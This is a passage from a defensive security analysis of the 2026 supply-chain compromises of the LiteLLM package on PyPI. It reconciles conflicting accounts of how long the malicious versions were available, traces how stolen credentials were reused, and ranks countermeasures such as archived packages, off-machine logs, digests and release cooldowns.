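Before a build machine disappears, the job should send its log, its list of installed packages and a record of its network connections to separate storage. As with the manifest, the job's own account should not be able to change what is already stored there. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used three engineers' GitHub accounts, one to change the release process, another to approve the release, and the third to delete the job records. Help Net Security reports that the deletion limited the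 logs available to investigators. One clue survived because it was stored with the container image. The image's build records listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm, but the genuine repository is BerriAI/litellm, without the first hyphen.

### How long the March versions were available

On 24 March 2026, TeamPCP published LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, both of which stole credentials. Published accounts disagree about how long they were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, and its founders repeat this in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) gives 08:30 to 11:25, and Xygeni gives about five and a half hours.

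PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI carried out the quarantine itself, so this figure should be reliable. Its download figures are also evidence against the 40-minute estimate. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, which would be nearly 3,000 a minute if they had been available for only 40 minutes. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute across all versions. Over 152 minutes, the same total is about 780 a minute, which is consistent with PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installations fetched the newest version.

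If LiteLLM's upload time of 10:39 is right, the quarantine would have started at 13:11. If Wiz's quarantine time of 11:25 is right instead, the upload would have been at 08:53. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is 11:58 on the first reading and 10:12 on the second, before LiteLLM says the malware existed. The first reading also fits better with *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the account by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI. FutureSearch added at 12:30 that version 1.82.7 was malicious too. The most likely window is therefore 10:39 to 13:11.

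The longer estimate probably runs until PyPI deleted the files. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts the deletion at 15:27, and LiteLLM's founders say it was complete by 16:00.

The choice of window decides which companies investigate further. The table shows whether each window would include a build that installed the newest LiteLLM at one of four times:

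| Window (UTC) | 09:00 | 11:00 | 12:50 | 14:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:39–11:19, LiteLLM's 40 minutes | No | Yes | No | No |
| 08:30–11:25, Wiz | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 10:39–13:11, LiteLLM's start and PyPI's duration | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10:39–16:00, LiteLLM's advice to users | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company that relied on the 40-minute figure would wrongly clear its 12:50 build. At PyPI's average rate, almost 90,000 of the 119,000 downloads fell outside those 40 minutes. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) puts the total at just over 40,000. As with the Paperclip skills, neither total is the number of victims.

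An operator should search the widest span, from 08:30 to 16:00. If it recorded resolved versions, it hardly needs the window at all.

### Stolen credentials last longer than the package

The March attack was one of a series. TeamPCP stole credentials through malicious code in Trivy, used one of them to publish the malicious LiteLLM versions, and on 27 March compromised telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. PyPI traces the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks to a token exposed through Trivy.

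It is less clear how the attackers obtained LiteLLM's token. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* gives the usual explanation, that LiteLLM's build process always installed the newest Trivy and so picked up the malicious version 0.69.4. But Boost Security Labs examined surviving build logs from 19 to 24 March and found that every run it sampled had installed the clean version, 0.69.3. LiteLLM's GitHub jobs did not use trivy-action either. Boost concludes that the machine and route involved in the theft remain unconfirmed. The link to Trivy is still probable, but nobody can show how the theft happened without the logs that recorded it.

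The stolen data remained dangerous long after PyPI removed the packages. Vanderlee and Carrera report that TeamPCP sells stolen data or shares it with extortion groups, so someone else may use a stolen password months later. In August 2026 the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the March theft and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security.

The October attack also began with an old credential. In May, LiteLLM had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the company noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October, an attacker used the key to reach the company's GitHub access tokens. The resulting malicious release stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and users downloaded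 it about 49,000 times. About four and a half hours after data left the victims' systems, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials.

The timeline compares these periods with two common lengths of log retention. Each character represents about a week:

```
                                  Mar Apr May Jun Jul Aug Sep Oct
Bad March releases on PyPI           |                              2.5 hours
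30-day log from 24 March             ====                           to 23 April
90-day log from 24 March             ============                   to 22 June
Stolen March data in circulation     ==================             over 4 months
Exposed LiteLLM key still valid           =======================   about 5 months
Bad October release on PyPI                                     |   under 2 hours
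```

If a company used GitHub's default log retention period, its logs from March would have been gone by the time it learned from the August analysis that its data was in the archive. It would have needed to keep them for about five months, even though the malicious package was available for less than three hours.

Suppliers' first explanations can also be wrong. On 21 October, LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had got in through a recently patched flaw. Two days later, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) identified the exposed master key instead and warned that some earlier updates had been inaccurate. LiteLLM left its original statements online with a note, so customers can see which of their own decisions relied on the earlier explanation.

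### Attacks that nobody has found

Most of the package attacks described so far were discovered within hours. Vanderlee and Carrera write that attacks on open-source packages are often "noisy" and that defenders find them much faster than other supply chain attacks. But such comparisons can include only attacks that somebody discovered, so a package may still be compromised after a few days without a reported problem.

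Many of these discoveries depended on attackers' mistakes. The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, and it also started Python again. Snyk explains that this set off an unintended chain of new processes, which used up the memory of a developer's computer and led him to the package. A more careful version could have stolen the same credentials without slowing the machine. Desimone's tool watched only the most popular packages (15,000 on each registry or 15,000 across both), so it would have missed an attack on a rarely used library.

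The known attacks can be a misleading sample of all attacks. Suppose there are 80 noisy attacks, of which defenders find 95% within a day, and 20 quiet ones, of which they find only 10%, after many months. They will know of 76 noisy attacks and 2 quiet ones, so 97% of the known attacks will have been found within a day. But 22 attacks remain undiscovered, and 18 of those are quiet. If there were 40 quiet attacks instead of 20, the share of known attacks found within a day would fall only from 97% to 95%, so defenders can infer almost nothing from it about how many quiet attacks there are.

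Recent data is also incomplete because attacks that take a long time to discover are still missing from it. Vanderlee and Carrera describe an intrusion into the servers that delivered updates for Notepad++, a text editor, which lasted from June to December 2025. A count of known attacks made that August would probably have left it out. Their assessment that such attacks on update systems remain rare has the same limitation. Growth figures are uncertain too. The number of malicious open-source packages that defenders identified rose by 1,444% from 2024 to 2025, but some of this increase may reflect more thorough searching.

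### What each countermeasure recovers

The most useful precautions for an investigator are the ones that preserve the most evidence. Ranked that way, archived copies come first and delayed adoption comes last:

| Countermeasure | What it recovers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Archived copies of everything installed | The code itself, which the investigator can examine, run in isolation and compare with new lists of malicious files | Storage, and the risk that someone installs a malicious copy |
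| Logs sent off the machine | What ran, when, and which addresses it contacted | Storage, privacy, and the risk that logs contain credentials |
| References by digest | Exactly which contents the operator used, but not the contents | Someone has to approve every update, including security fixes |
| Delayed adoption of new releases | Nothing, but it prevents some infections | Security fixes arrive later |

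An archive lets the operator reexamine old files when it learns something new. If a security firm describes a hidden backdoor in 2028, the shop can search its 2026 packages for it. A one-gigabyte image saved every working day comes to about 260 gigabytes a year, which costs roughly five dollars a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. For a hosted model, saved replies are the nearest substitute for an archived file.

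Logs record what an archived package did on the operator's machines, but attackers can target them too. In March 2026 LiteLLM disclosed a bug that could write customers' API keys into its logs in readable form. Logs therefore need the same secret scanning and access limits as the manifest.

A digest lets an investigator borrow a sample from a security firm and confirm that it is the file the operator installed.

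Delayed adoption, often called a cooldown, means not installing a release until it has been public for some time. PyPI uses three days in its examples, and Vanderlee and Carrera recommend at least 24 hours for npm packages. The following table shows how a three-day delay would have worked against attacks for which the dates are known:

| Attack | Time until withdrawal or discovery | Blocked by a three-day delay? |
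|---|---|---|
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October | 1 hour 44 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| axios | About 3 hours | Yes |
| telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| Cline | About 8 hours | Yes |
| Paperclip skills | About 3 weeks | No |
| xz | About a month | No |
| SolarWinds | Nearly 10 months | No |

Delay works partly because other people install new releases first and suffer the consequences. If everyone waited three days, the developer whose computer ran out of memory would not have found the LiteLLM malware on the first morning. But Desimone found the axios attack by comparing files, without installing anything, and automated scanners can do this while users wait, so a general delay would prevent only some discoveries.

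A three-day delay does the most harm when a new release fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, because it gives them three more days. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that propose updates automatically, exempt security updates from the delay by default. The exemption applies only if someone has published an advisory, so a fix released without one is still delayed. An operator can also override the delay for a single package, but should first compare the new release with the previous one, since an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. Some older package managers ignore the delay setting without warning, so the operator should test it by trying to install a package released that day.
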